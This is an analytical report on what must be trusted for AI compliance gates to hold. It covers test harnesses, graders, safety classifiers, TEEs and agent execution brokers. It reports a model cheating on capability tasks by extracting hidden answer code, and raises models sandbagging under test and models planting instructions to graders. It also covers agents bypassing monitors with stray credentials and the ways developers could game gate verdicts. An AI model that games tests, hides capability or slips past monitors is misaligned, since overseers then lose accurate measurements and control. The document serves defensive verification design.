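# The trusted computing base of compliance gates for AI systems

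## Compliance gates and the trusted computing base

A compliance gate is a check whose verdict decides whether an AI model, a release or an action may proceed. The rule it applies may come from a statute, a treaty, a contract or the developer's own safety policy. Even a careful audit is not a gate in this sense if nobody has to act on its report.

A release gate operates once, before deployment. The developer runs a test, compares the result with a limit, and then ships the model or holds it back. A runtime gate operates on every request or action while the model is in service. People can spend weeks on a release gate's single verdict, but it may stop being true as engineers keep changing the system. A runtime gate applies to the current system, but it has to be reliable over millions of verdicts, most of which nobody monitors.

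Suppose a rule lets a developer serve a model only if two conditions hold:

- (a) the model scores below a set threshold on a test of dangerous capability, say the ability to give working help with a biological weapon; and
- (b) a safety classifier, a second model that its makers have trained to recognise dangerous content, screens every request and every response.

Condition (a) is a release gate and condition (b) is a runtime gate. Each ends in a simple verdict, but "passed" is meaningful only if someone loaded the right model, the scoring script counted correctly, the threshold in the configuration file matches the one in the rule, and the machine ran the check correctly. In computer security, the set of things that must work for a verdict to be trustworthy is called the trusted computing base (TCB).

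### The part that has to work

The standard definition of the TCB comes from the US Department of Defense's (1985) *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book, which was used to grade computers for handling classified information. It defines the TCB as all the mechanisms within a computer system, including hardware, firmware (the software built into devices) and ordinary software, that together enforce a security policy. The definition adds that correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. The threshold in condition (a) is one such parameter, so an employee who types 0.5 where the rule has 0.05 defeats the gate without changing any code.

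It makes sense to draw the boundary of a compliance gate's trusted computing base wider than the Orange Book did, to include every component whose failure could make the verdict wrong or void, including test data, keys and people. Ross Anderson gives a practical reason in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook. The word "system" has at least six meanings, from a single component such as a smartcard to the product together with its staff, management and customers. Vendors and evaluators mostly mean the component, while businesses mostly mean the whole. Some systems have been certified as secure because of their hardware, then broken badly when a particular application ran on them.

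Ross Anderson uses a US National Security Agency (NSA) definition in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. His example of someone trusted but not trustworthy is an NSA employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat. Each component added to the TCB therefore adds a way for the policy to fail. Condition (b) makes the classifier trusted on the day the rule takes effect, but the evidence on whether it is trustworthy may be poor.

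This is why designers try to keep the base small. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle economy of mechanism in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a flaw opening an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, because normal users don't try improper paths. Finding it requires reading the software line by line and examining the hardware, which is feasible only if there is little to read. The Department of Defense concluded that systems whose designers added security afterwards belong in the lower evaluation classes, because their TCB spreads over much of the system. A gate that engineers add to existing serving software is likely to have the same problem.

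*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the TCB as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. A decision to grant access may require searching databases and sending messages to distant servers, but once the information is gathered, a very simple algorithm can check that it justifies the decision. With the right organisation, only that algorithm, the encryption mechanism and the keys need to be in the TCB. Everything else has to be "fail-secure", meaning that if an untrusted part breaks, the system may wrongly refuse access but will not wrongly grant it.

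Part of the example gate fits this pattern. A digital signature is a value computed from a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, which confirms that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If the test machine signs its result, the file can travel over any network and sit on any disk. If the file goes missing, the model stays unreleased, which is the safe way to fail. The score itself is harder to check, because no simple algorithm can tell from the figure "3.1 per cent" whether the model really scored 3.1 per cent. The signature shows who vouched for the number but not how it was produced. So either the machinery that produced the score stays inside the TCB, or somebody runs the test again, or the developer supplies a mathematical proof of the computation.

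### The reference monitor

The TCB is the list of what must work. The reference monitor is an older idea about how to build the part that does the enforcing. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote up the work of a panel for the US Air Force (this is James Anderson, no connection with the textbook). The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it, and any of them might be hostile. The panel's answer was a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It set three requirements:

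1. The mechanism must be tamperproof.
2. It must operate on every access, without exception.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Without the first requirement, an attacker can change the check, and without the third, nobody can know that the check works in all cases. As for the second, Anderson pointed out that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to analyse. For example, if the developer's staff can query the model by an internal route that skips the classifier, then all the software on that route, and whatever decides who may use it, is part of the TCB of condition (b).

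The panel's example was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But programs called on the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the register did not check every access. Treating the supervisor as the reference monitor would have failed a different requirement, because the supervisor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

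Condition (b) has a similar difficulty. The code that forces each request through the classifier can be short enough for engineers to inspect, but the classifier is a neural network, and nobody knows how to test one completely. A gate's reference monitor can therefore be sound even though the judgements it enforces are unreliable.

A compliance gate also needs a rule for what to do when its classifier crashes or takes too long. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system refuse by default and grant access only on explicit permission, because people notice mistaken refusals sooner than mistaken grants of access. Customers complain within minutes if a broken classifier blocks their requests, but if it lets them through, service continues as usual and the failure may last for months.

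### When the developer owns the machine

Anderson states that the reference monitor presupposes reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machines and storage media, protected communications, and working hardware. These assumptions were fair for an Air Force computer centre because the operator wanted the policy enforced. Ordinary computer security makes much the same assumption about whoever owns the machine, even in its definitions. Saltzer and Schroeder define an unauthorised act as one contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information, so by their definition a developer who edits its own test score has done nothing unauthorised.

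Security measures usually protect a machine's owner from outsiders, but a gate that the developer runs on its own machines must be protected from the owner. The developer employs the administrators, writes the software, holds the keys and has physical access to the hardware. It may also have a strong motive to get a pass, given how much a release can be worth and how close its rivals are. Passwords, locks and access lists keep outsiders away from the check, but they do not stop the developer and may also keep the inspector out.

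The parties are now a prover, who claims compliance, and a verifier, who needs convincing, instead of an owner and an intruder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a verifier that checks periodically, on the basis of declarations, and provers that try to prove their compliance, "perhaps falsely". Here the prover is the developer, and the verifier may be a regulator, a customer or another government. The verifier would like to take the model away and test it, but the developer will not readily hand over the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which are among its most valuable secrets.

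The verifier therefore needs evidence from the prover's machines that the prover cannot forge. Signatures and cryptographic hashes help with this. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and finding a different file with that hash is computationally infeasible. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights commits to those weights without revealing them.

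A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a developer could use one to demonstrate properties of a workload to a regulator without revealing the model's architecture, training data or weights. The same assessment rates the technique as still needing research and development before it is good enough for governance on AI chips.

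Even with a perfected TEE, the verifier would have to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys instead of the developer's administrators. Whether that is an improvement depends on who is likely to cheat, and Anderson listed defining the threats as the first step in building a secure system. For a developer-run gate, it is useful to distinguish three adversaries.

A careless developer wants the gate to work but makes mistakes. Its engineers fine-tune the model after testing it and forget to test it again, or they add a new route to the model without the classifier. Simple measures are quite effective against this adversary. They include automatic hash comparison, logs, safe defaults and having a colleague review changes, and the developer can run all of them itself.

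A dishonest company wants the pass whatever the model can do. It can switch off the comparison, rewrite the logs and instruct the colleague. The commercial systems that the Air Force panel examined had failed similarly, though against hostile users rather than owners. Their designers had assumed that violations would be accidents. The controls contained accidents, but every known attempt by a hired team to break in had succeeded. Against a dishonest company, at least part of the TCB has to be beyond the company's reach, for instance in keys inside a chip made by another firm. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an organisational version, a lock that needs two keys held by different organisations, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. A company is also limited by employees who may talk, courts that can compel it to produce documents, and its budget.

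A state has fewer of these limits. It may be able to order a chip maker within its borders to sign false reports, take processors apart in a national laboratory, or build a data centre that it never declares. A chip that is sufficient for a regulator checking a company may therefore be insufficient between two governments when one has jurisdiction over the chip maker. For this reason, some treaty proposals try to avoid relying on processors that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device that taps an AI cluster's network traffic and captures it for later verification. Such a device would be excessive if the only threat were carelessness. Too little protection is more dangerous than too much, because a base that is adequate against one of these adversaries may fail completely against the next without any visible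 change in its verdicts.

### Four claims behind a verdict

Once it is clear whom the gate has to withstand, there remains the question of what a pass is supposed to establish. A credible gate has to support four claims, and each can be false while the other three are true:

1. The check ran correctly.
2. It ran on the model that the developer actually serves.
3. Everything that the rule covers went through it.
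4. The check measures what the rule is about.

The first claim is about execution. Suppose the test software has a time limit and counts every unfinished question as one the model could not answer. An overloaded machine will then produce an incorrectly low score, which is a pass under condition (a), even though nobody lied and the right model was tested.

The second claim is that the verdict applies to the system in service. Matching hashes for the tested and served weights are good evidence for this, but the system's behavior also depends on the instructions the developer places before each conversation, access to search or laboratory software, and the version of the classifier. Components from outside suppliers make the problem worse. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which proposes software that automatically inspects AI systems for compliance, notes that these systems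 often contain third-party models and datasets, some of them accessible only through a remote interface. It considers how to attest these components to the inspector an open problem. Some of the existing tools it reviews judge a system only from text, such as technical documentation, so a pass from one of them is a finding about the documents rather than the system itself.

The third claim, completeness, is unusual because the gate cannot establish it alone. A record of ten million screened requests does not rule out another million that bypassed the gate. Similarly, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that someone with a perfect suite of evaluations could still be unaware of hidden models that should have gone through it. It proposes accounting for all large-scale computing, so that any use without a compliant explanation stands out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without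 Mutually Trusted Processors* also treats comprehensiveness as a separate goal of verification, alongside correctness and compliance.

The fourth claim is scientific, and hashes, signatures and TEEs cannot establish it. A multiple-choice test on virology may be a poor measure of whether a model can help someone through months of laboratory work. A model may also score below its ability, either because it was prompted poorly or because training has taught it to underperform when it detects a test. For condition (b), the classifier may catch dangerous requests in plain English but miss them in a cipher. The evidence has to come from experiments that compare the test score with the ability the rule names, and from experiments in which people try to get dangerous material past the classifier.

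## Listing everything a gate's verdict depends on

A component belongs in a gate's trusted computing base if, by being wrong or malicious, it could cause the gate to return a pass when the correct verdict is a fail. It can stay out if the worst it can do is turn a pass into a fail or stop the gate from returning a verdict.

What belongs on the list depends on what people take "pass" to mean. Condition (b) of the example gate requires a safety classifier to screen every request and response, which even a classifier that catches nothing can do. But regulators care whether any dangerous request got a useful answer, and one does as soon as the classifier misses it. A list that omits the classifier's accuracy is therefore too short, even if it follows the wording of the rule.

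The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the verdict out as a sentence that could be true or false.
2. Work backwards from the verdict: which program wrote the result, what that program read, and who could have changed either.
3. Put the question to each component twice, once assuming an honest error and once assuming that the developer controls the component and wants a pass.
4. Do the same for whatever the component itself depends on, and stop only at something that the verifier can check directly or has to believe.

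Step 3 treats accidental faults and deliberate manipulation separately because their effects on the verdict can differ. If the test software draws 200 questions at random from a pool of 2,000, an accidental fault in the random number generator will rarely matter much. But a developer who can choose the generator's starting value can try a thousand values and keep the draw on which the model does worst.

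The same test can also need a different trusted computing base depending on whether the rule requires a low or a high score. Condition (a) requires a low score, so anything that lowers the score is a threat, such as a clumsy prompt or an answer cut off halfway. If a rule required a high score, such as refusing 99 per cent of dangerous requests, the threat would be anything that raises the score, such as test questions that leaked into the training data.

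A component can come off the list when something simpler catches its errors. For example, the disk that stores the weights might corrupt them, but a hash comparison would reveal the corruption, so the list includes the hash comparison instead of the disk.

### The example gate, component by component

The table applies the question to both conditions of the example gate. A verdict depends on four claims, which the table labels execution (the check ran correctly), identity (it ran on the model in service), completeness (everything the rule covers went through it) and validity (it measures what the rule is about).

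| Component | How it could cause a wrong pass | Who controls it | Claims affected | How a verifier could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and threshold | Someone enters 0.5 for 0.05 | Regulator writes it, developer enters it | Execution, validity | Compare the configuration file with the published rule |
| Test questions | They are faulty, or the developer trained the model to fail them | Test author, and any developer holding a copy | Validity | Expert audit; a second, secret set |
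| Scoring rule | It counts timeouts or cheating as inability | Test author or developer | Validity | Rescore the stored answers under other rules |
| Grader | It misses dangerous answers | Developer or the grading model's supplier | Execution, validity | People relabel a sample |
| Safety classifier | It misses dangerous requests or responses | Developer | Validity | Attack it; label a sample of allowed traffic |
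| Test harness (puts the questions and collects the answers) | It prompts badly or loses answers | Developer | Execution, validity | Read the code; repeat the test with another harness |
| Weights file | The tested file differs from the served one | Developer | Identity | Compare hashes at the test and in service |
| Inference engine (runs the weights) | It cuts answers short, or loads a weaker model for the test | Developer, often using open-source code | Execution, identity | Recompute a sample elsewhere |
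| Operating system | An administrator alters answers in memory | Developer | Execution, identity, completeness | Attest the loaded system |
| Hypervisor (divides one machine into several virtual ones) | It rewrites memory or redirects traffic | Developer or cloud provider | Execution, identity, completeness | Use a TEE that shuts it out |
| Firmware | It loads altered software and reports the approved version | Manufacturers write it, developer installs it | Execution, identity | Check attested version numbers |
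| CPU | A flawed or opened chip signs a false report | Chip maker designs it, developer has custody | Execution, identity | Maker's certificates; physical inspection |
| GPU | It returns wrong results | Chip maker designs it, developer has custody | Execution, identity | Attestation; recompute on other hardware |
| Signing keys | The holder signs a result that no test produced | Developer or chip maker | Execution, identity | Require a second signature from outside |
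| Log | Missing entries hide failed runs or bypasses | Developer | Completeness | Keep copies outside the company |
| Build system | It inserts code that the source lacks | Developer | Execution, identity | Rebuild from source and compare |
| Staff with override rights | They waive a fail | Developer | Completeness | Require outside approval and a record |

There is no row that the developer can't touch. Even the processors, which other companies design, are in its own building.

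The log matters even for a release gate that produces a single verdict. Suppose a model is slightly over the limit, but its answers vary randomly enough that it has a 20 per cent chance of scoring below the limit on any one run. A developer that runs the test ten times and submits the best result has an 89 per cent chance of passing. Every run was conducted honestly, so only a complete record of all ten would reveal the problem.

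NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to running AI models in confidential virtual machines, contains a similar table. For each party, it lists what the party owns, what the others trust it for and what they don't trust it with. The model provider supplies the encrypted weights and the contents of the virtual machine, a platform operator runs the hardware, and a separate authority releases the decryption key after checking what the machine loaded. This works because these are different organisations. On a developer-run gate, one company is the model provider, the platform operator and the application developer, and quite possibly the key-release authority too. The guide also lists what its design does not protect against, including vulnerable inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, physical attack, and a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider. The last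 exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to protect the model provider from everyone else, but for a compliance gate the model provider is the party under suspicion.

Verifiers should base the list on how the system is actually set up, since product descriptions tend to be idealised. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) found that all the major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software, although confidential computing is meant to exclude them. On AMD's version of the technology, the measurement taken at launch typically covers only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the operating system, and leaves out the operating system itself and the files. A verifier who relies on the machine being "attested" may therefore not have checked the operating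 system.

For the upper rows, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The record ties together a hash of the original application, a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read, a measurement of the model and the scoring rubric, the time and the output. An equivalent record for condition (a) would cover the questions, harness, grader, weights and answers, so that nobody could later substitute a more lenient rubric. In Bicakci's design, the software that cleans up the documents runs outside the TEE, but it is still part of the trusted computing base because it could delete a damaging passage and change the score.

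### Test questions and scoring rules

Computer security people usually use "trusted computing base" to mean the items in the lower half of the table. Two cases from 2026 show that the items in the upper half can change a verdict just as easily.

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, reported on its attempt to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, based on over 100 coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

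Now imagine a gate that allows release only if the time horizon is below 40 hours. The result depends on what the scoring rule does with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range | Fail |

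The model, tasks and hardware are the same in every row. Each rule can be defended. The standard rule counts cheating as failure, since a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model may have been able to solve the problem honestly, in which case the rule makes it look weaker than it is. This error is dangerous under a gate that requires a low score, because the gate could pass a model it should stop. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work it didn't do, and discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks.

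A gate's rule therefore has to specify, before anyone runs the test, how to treat cheating. It also has to specify whether the threshold applies to the estimate or to the upper end of the interval, which reaches 40 hours even under the standard rule. The trusted computing base also includes the method for detecting cheating, because an honest solution misclassified as cheating lowers the score, and the prompts, because METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

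METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A gate that compares one number with a threshold cannot fall back on judgement in this way. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. A developer would gain nothing by blocking a report if the gate refuses by default.

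The other case concerns the questions themselves. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. The model writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had material flaws. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

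The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set of 500. If all of these are practically impossible for a model that hasn't seen the answers, no such model can score much above 84 per cent, whatever its ability. A gate that blocked release at 85 per cent would then let every such model through.

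The same audit found an error in the opposite direction. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement, for at least some problems, which indicates that they had seen those problems in training. This inflates scores, which under condition (a) leads to false alarms, the safer mistake. But a developer that has the questions can also train its model to get them wrong, so the verdict also depends on keeping the questions secret.

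OpenAI recommended replacing the old set with a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the newer tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. An automated review backed by a researcher judged 27.4 per cent of the tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1 per cent broken, so an expert audit reduces the uncertainty about test questions without removing it. The harness can also be at fault. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes).

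### Graders and classifiers have error rates

A computer can't test laboratory instructions by running them, as it can with code, so for condition (a) somebody has to read each answer and decide whether it would really help to make a weapon. When there are thousands of answers, developers often give this job to another language model.

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) objects that such a judge is itself a black box, and that we cannot verify that it identifies harm correctly. This is true of any single judgement, but people can label a sample of answers themselves and count how often the judge agrees with them, which gives the verifier an error rate.

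Sensitivity is the share of dangerous answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it leaves alone. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers in the test and 62 are dangerous. That is 6.2 per cent, which is over a threshold of 5 per cent, so the model should fail. A grader with a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 100 per cent will flag only about 31 answers, so the gate will record a rate of about 3.1 per cent and pass the model.

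Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. On average,

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

and solving this for the true rate gives a correction that statisticians have long used for imperfect tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

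In practice nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. Suppose people label 50 dangerous and 200 harmless answers, and the grader wrongly flags 2 of the harmless ones. The table shows what a reported rate of 3.1 per cent on 1,000 answers then implies, calculated with the interval formula from Lee and colleagues.

| Dangerous answers the grader caught | Best estimate of the true rate | 95% interval |
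|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 2.7% | 0 to 4.9% |
| 25 of 50 | 4.3% | 0 to 7.9% |
| 15 of 50 | 7.2% | 0 to 13.3% |

With the best of these graders, the upper end of the interval is just below the 5 per cent threshold. With the middle one, the best estimate still passes, but the interval extends well above the threshold, so the result is no longer good evidence that the model meets the rule. With the worst one, the model probably fails. The gate would have recorded 3.1 per cent in all three cases, so a developer that wants a pass can get one by choosing a worse grader. Applying the threshold to the upper end of the corrected interval would remedy this, because a poor grader would then make it harder to pass.

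*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as the judge gets worse, because the formula divides by a number close to zero when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The correction also relies on the grader being as good on the model under test as it was on the labelled sample. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that agree well with people on ordinary outputs can fall to near chance on outputs of a different kind. The labelled sample should therefore include answers from the model that the gate is about to judge.

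A language model's error rate also depends on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated domains such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Laboratory protocols are technical advice, so an error rate measured on violent content is probably too low for condition (a).

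Writing the regulator's definition of "dangerous" into the grader's instructions may not help much either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found them broadly unlikely to change their evaluations when the definition of safety differed from the one they already had. The grader can therefore apply a different rule from the written one even if no one has altered a file. A verifier can look for this by giving the grader cases that the two definitions classify differently.

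The grader also reads text that the tested model wrote. Bicakci considers a similar problem, in which an applicant hides instructions to the scoring model in white text or in a document's metadata, and proposes screening for such passages and recording every suspicious one. An answer to a test question could likewise contain instructions to the grader, particularly if the developer trained the model to produce them.

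The safety classifier in condition (b) has the same kinds of error, but at a much larger scale. Developers already run gates of this type. Anthropic describes a two-stage gate in which a probe of the model's internal activity, which uses little compute, screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol with classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it.

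In a two-stage design, whatever the probe misses never reaches the second, better classifier. If 100 of ten million daily exchanges are dangerous, the probe catches 98 of them, and the second classifier blocks 97 per cent of those 98, then about 95 are blocked and 5 get through, even though the log correctly records that the system screened all ten million.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's system refuses 0.05 per cent of production traffic. It also reports that in over 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This second result is good evidence against a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards on any question). It isn't a miss rate, because an attack that worked on three of the eight questions wouldn't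 count as a success. Misses are harder to count in service than refusals, because someone has to know which of the allowed requests were dangerous.

### Keeping language models outside the base

Because these error rates are hard to determine, one option is to design the gate with no language model in its trusted computing base. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, describe such a design for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The language model can only propose an action. Deterministic software then checks that the request has the right format, that the agent has permission to use this tool with these parameters, and that the agent is within its budget. If the request passes, the software carries out the action in a restricted environment and logs it. The system refuses if the permission is ambiguous, or if the policy software or the log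 is unavailable.

Sharma and Shah's trusted computing base includes the policy engine, the permission checks, the mediation layer that all tool calls must pass through, the restricted environment's controls and the audit log. It excludes language models, retrieval systems, summarisers and classifiers, all of which may be wrong or influenced by an attacker.

This works well for rules about form. Suppose an agent may pay invoices of up to $500 to suppliers on an approved list. The model might misread an invoice or follow instructions a fraudster has hidden in one, but the gate will still block a payment of $600 or a payment to an unknown account. Nothing the model does can turn a fail into a pass, so the model is outside the base for this rule.

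Many safety rules are about meaning. "No working help with a biological weapon" can't be reduced to checking an amount and a list of names. A keyword filter is deterministic, but anyone can get round it by rephrasing the request, and it will block many ordinary medical requests. Something has to interpret the text, and with millions of requests a day that will mostly be a language model or a classifier built on one.

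Sharma and Shah concede much of this, accepting that some policy checks, such as classifying data by its meaning, may depend on probabilistic classifiers, and that only the way the system acts on the classifier's output remains deterministic. But they keep the classifier outside the trusted computing base, which they define as the components responsible for enforcement, mediation and the integrity of the audit. This is consistent with their definition, but if the classifier wrongly labels a request harmless, the gate returns a pass when the truth is a fail, so by the boundary question the classifier belongs inside. A verifier who took their list as everything the verdict depends on would omit the classifier, which is the component most likely to fail.

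The design still helps with rules about meaning, because it separates enforcement from judgement. If the log records the classifier's version, input and output, investigators can find out which one failed.

A designer can also limit the damage from classifier errors by letting the classifier refuse requests but never grant permission. For example, deterministic software might restrict a model with advanced biological knowledge to customers whose identity the developer has verified, and the classifier would screen only their requests. A classifier error could then let a verified customer obtain something dangerous, but it couldn't give anyone else access to the model. However, the developer would also turn away legitimate users who can't or won't prove who they are.

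Sharma and Shah also acknowledge that a gate that checks actions one at a time can miss harm that results from a series of permissible steps. The agent with a $500 limit could pay the same supplier forty times. A running total would catch that and is as simple to check as the original limit. But if someone spreads the design of a weapon over a dozen innocent-looking questions, the gate has to evaluate the conversation as a whole, and there is no deterministic way to do that.

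## Placing the gate so that nothing bypasses it

A policy has no effect on an action that is never checked against it. AI agents make all three requirements of a reference monitor (that it covers every access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify) harder to meet. An agent can write and run its own programs, so it may reach a resource by a route the designers never considered. It often runs under the same user account as the software that checks it, which may let it edit that software's files. Many rules concern the meaning of a text, so designers are tempted to have another language model enforce them, but nobody can verify a language model completely.

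### One action from proposal to log entry

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, use the example of an agent that manages a company's cloud servers and wants to open a port in the firewall for a new service. With a runtime gate in place, the action goes through five steps:

1. The agent's language model proposes the action as a structured request, which names the operation, the firewall, and the exact port and addresses.
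2. Software outside the model intercepts the request before it has any effect.
3. A policy engine compares the request with the rules and with the current state of the network.
4. The gate releases the action or refuses it.
5. The gate records the request, the verdict and the result in a log that the agent cannot alter.

The request in step 3 has to be the one that runs. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent turns a user's wish into a goal, then a plan, then a concrete command, and that an approval may cover an earlier version than the one that runs. It proposes that the gate judge only the final command, with every parameter filled in, and decide again if anything relevant changes afterwards.

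This pseudocode refuses whenever part of the monitor fails:

```
run(action):
    verdict = REFUSE
    try, within a time limit:
        log("proposed", action)
        verdict = evaluate(policy, action, current_state)
        log(verdict, action)
    on any error or timeout:
        verdict = REFUSE

    if verdict is not ALLOW:
        return "refused"

    credential = issue_credential(action, short_lifetime)
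    result = send(action, credential)
    log("result", action, result)
    return result
```

A crashed policy engine, a slow database and a full log disk all end in a refusal. The last four lines are harder to make safe, because if the program crashes just after sending the command, nobody knows whether the port is open. Unless the system can prove that nothing happened, He and Yu's design treats the approval as used up, and the agent has to apply again. They simulated 50 crashes. The 25 that came before the command went out changed nothing. In the 25 that came during or just after, the recovery software correctly established what had happened without repeating the command.

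### The monitor must hold the only working credentials

Nothing in the pseudocode forces the agent to call the gate. If the cloud password sits in a configuration file on the agent's machine, a script that the agent writes can use it to open the port directly, and the change will not appear in the gate's log. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), mediation is incomplete as long as the agent has access to credentials left in its surroundings or direct connections to tools, however carefully the designers have built the official interface. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) likewise calls mediation complete only if the agent has no other way to act. Current practice falls far short of this. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), agents today get broad, copyable secrets, protected by controls that "the agent itself can be talked out of".

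The remedy is to take the credentials away from the agent, give them to the monitor, and set up the resource to reject everyone else. In He and Yu's design, a separate admission service examines the agent's proposal and signs a certificate for the exact operation, target and parameters. At the moment of execution, the broker, which is the only party able to make the change, checks that the signature is valid, that the request matches the certificate, and that the certificate hasn't been revoked or used before. It also checks that the network hasn't changed since the approval, because an administrator may have shut down the relevant part. If every check passes, the broker obtains a temporary credential for this one operation, carries out the operation and signs a record.

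The resource itself must also refuse changes that bypass the broker. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, an organisation-wide policy blocks high-risk changes by anyone but the broker. On Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines, only the broker's account may create, change or delete protected resources, and a checking service rejects any change without a valid certificate. The temporary credentials last 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 15 minutes on AWS, the shortest lifetime AWS offers. A stolen credential poses a narrowly limited danger until it expires.

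He and Yu measured the delay over 5,000 trials. The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change that takes 12.5 milliseconds directly, and 136.9 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change that takes 85. Most of the added time was spent querying the current state and obtaining the temporary credential. The delay is negligible for a firewall change, but He and Yu rule out the design for control loops that run in microseconds. Revoking all outstanding certificates took up to 5.2 seconds to have effect, because the broker polls for updates every five seconds.

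He and Yu also sent their system 1,000 bad requests of each of nine kinds, including forged, expired and reused certificates, and it refused them all. This is good evidence that the checks work as written, but little evidence that they can't be bypassed, because every request went to the broker or its own proxy. He and Yu list a direct call to the cloud as the first threat, and they handle it by assuming that the cloud rejects every identity except the broker's. They didn't test how often attackers could manipulate an agent, or how many tasks agents still completed.

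This assumption is the weak point of a developer-run gate. The developer's own administrators write the organisation-wide policy and can add exceptions to it. Authorised staff can also sign an emergency override. He and Yu argue that this override leaves their guarantee intact because agents don't hold the emergency credentials. That is true if the agent is the adversary, but if the developer is, its staff have a second way to reach everything behind the gate. Wu and colleagues describe complete mediation as a property of the deployment that correct decision logic cannot establish.

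A verifier can at least test the deployment by having someone attempt a direct change under the agent's identity, then an ordinary engineer's, then an administrator's, and checking whether the cloud blocks each one. The verifier also needs to know who can edit the policy and to have a record of edits kept outside the company, because an administrator could open a second route for ten minutes and close it before the next inspection.

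### A policy engine with fixed rules

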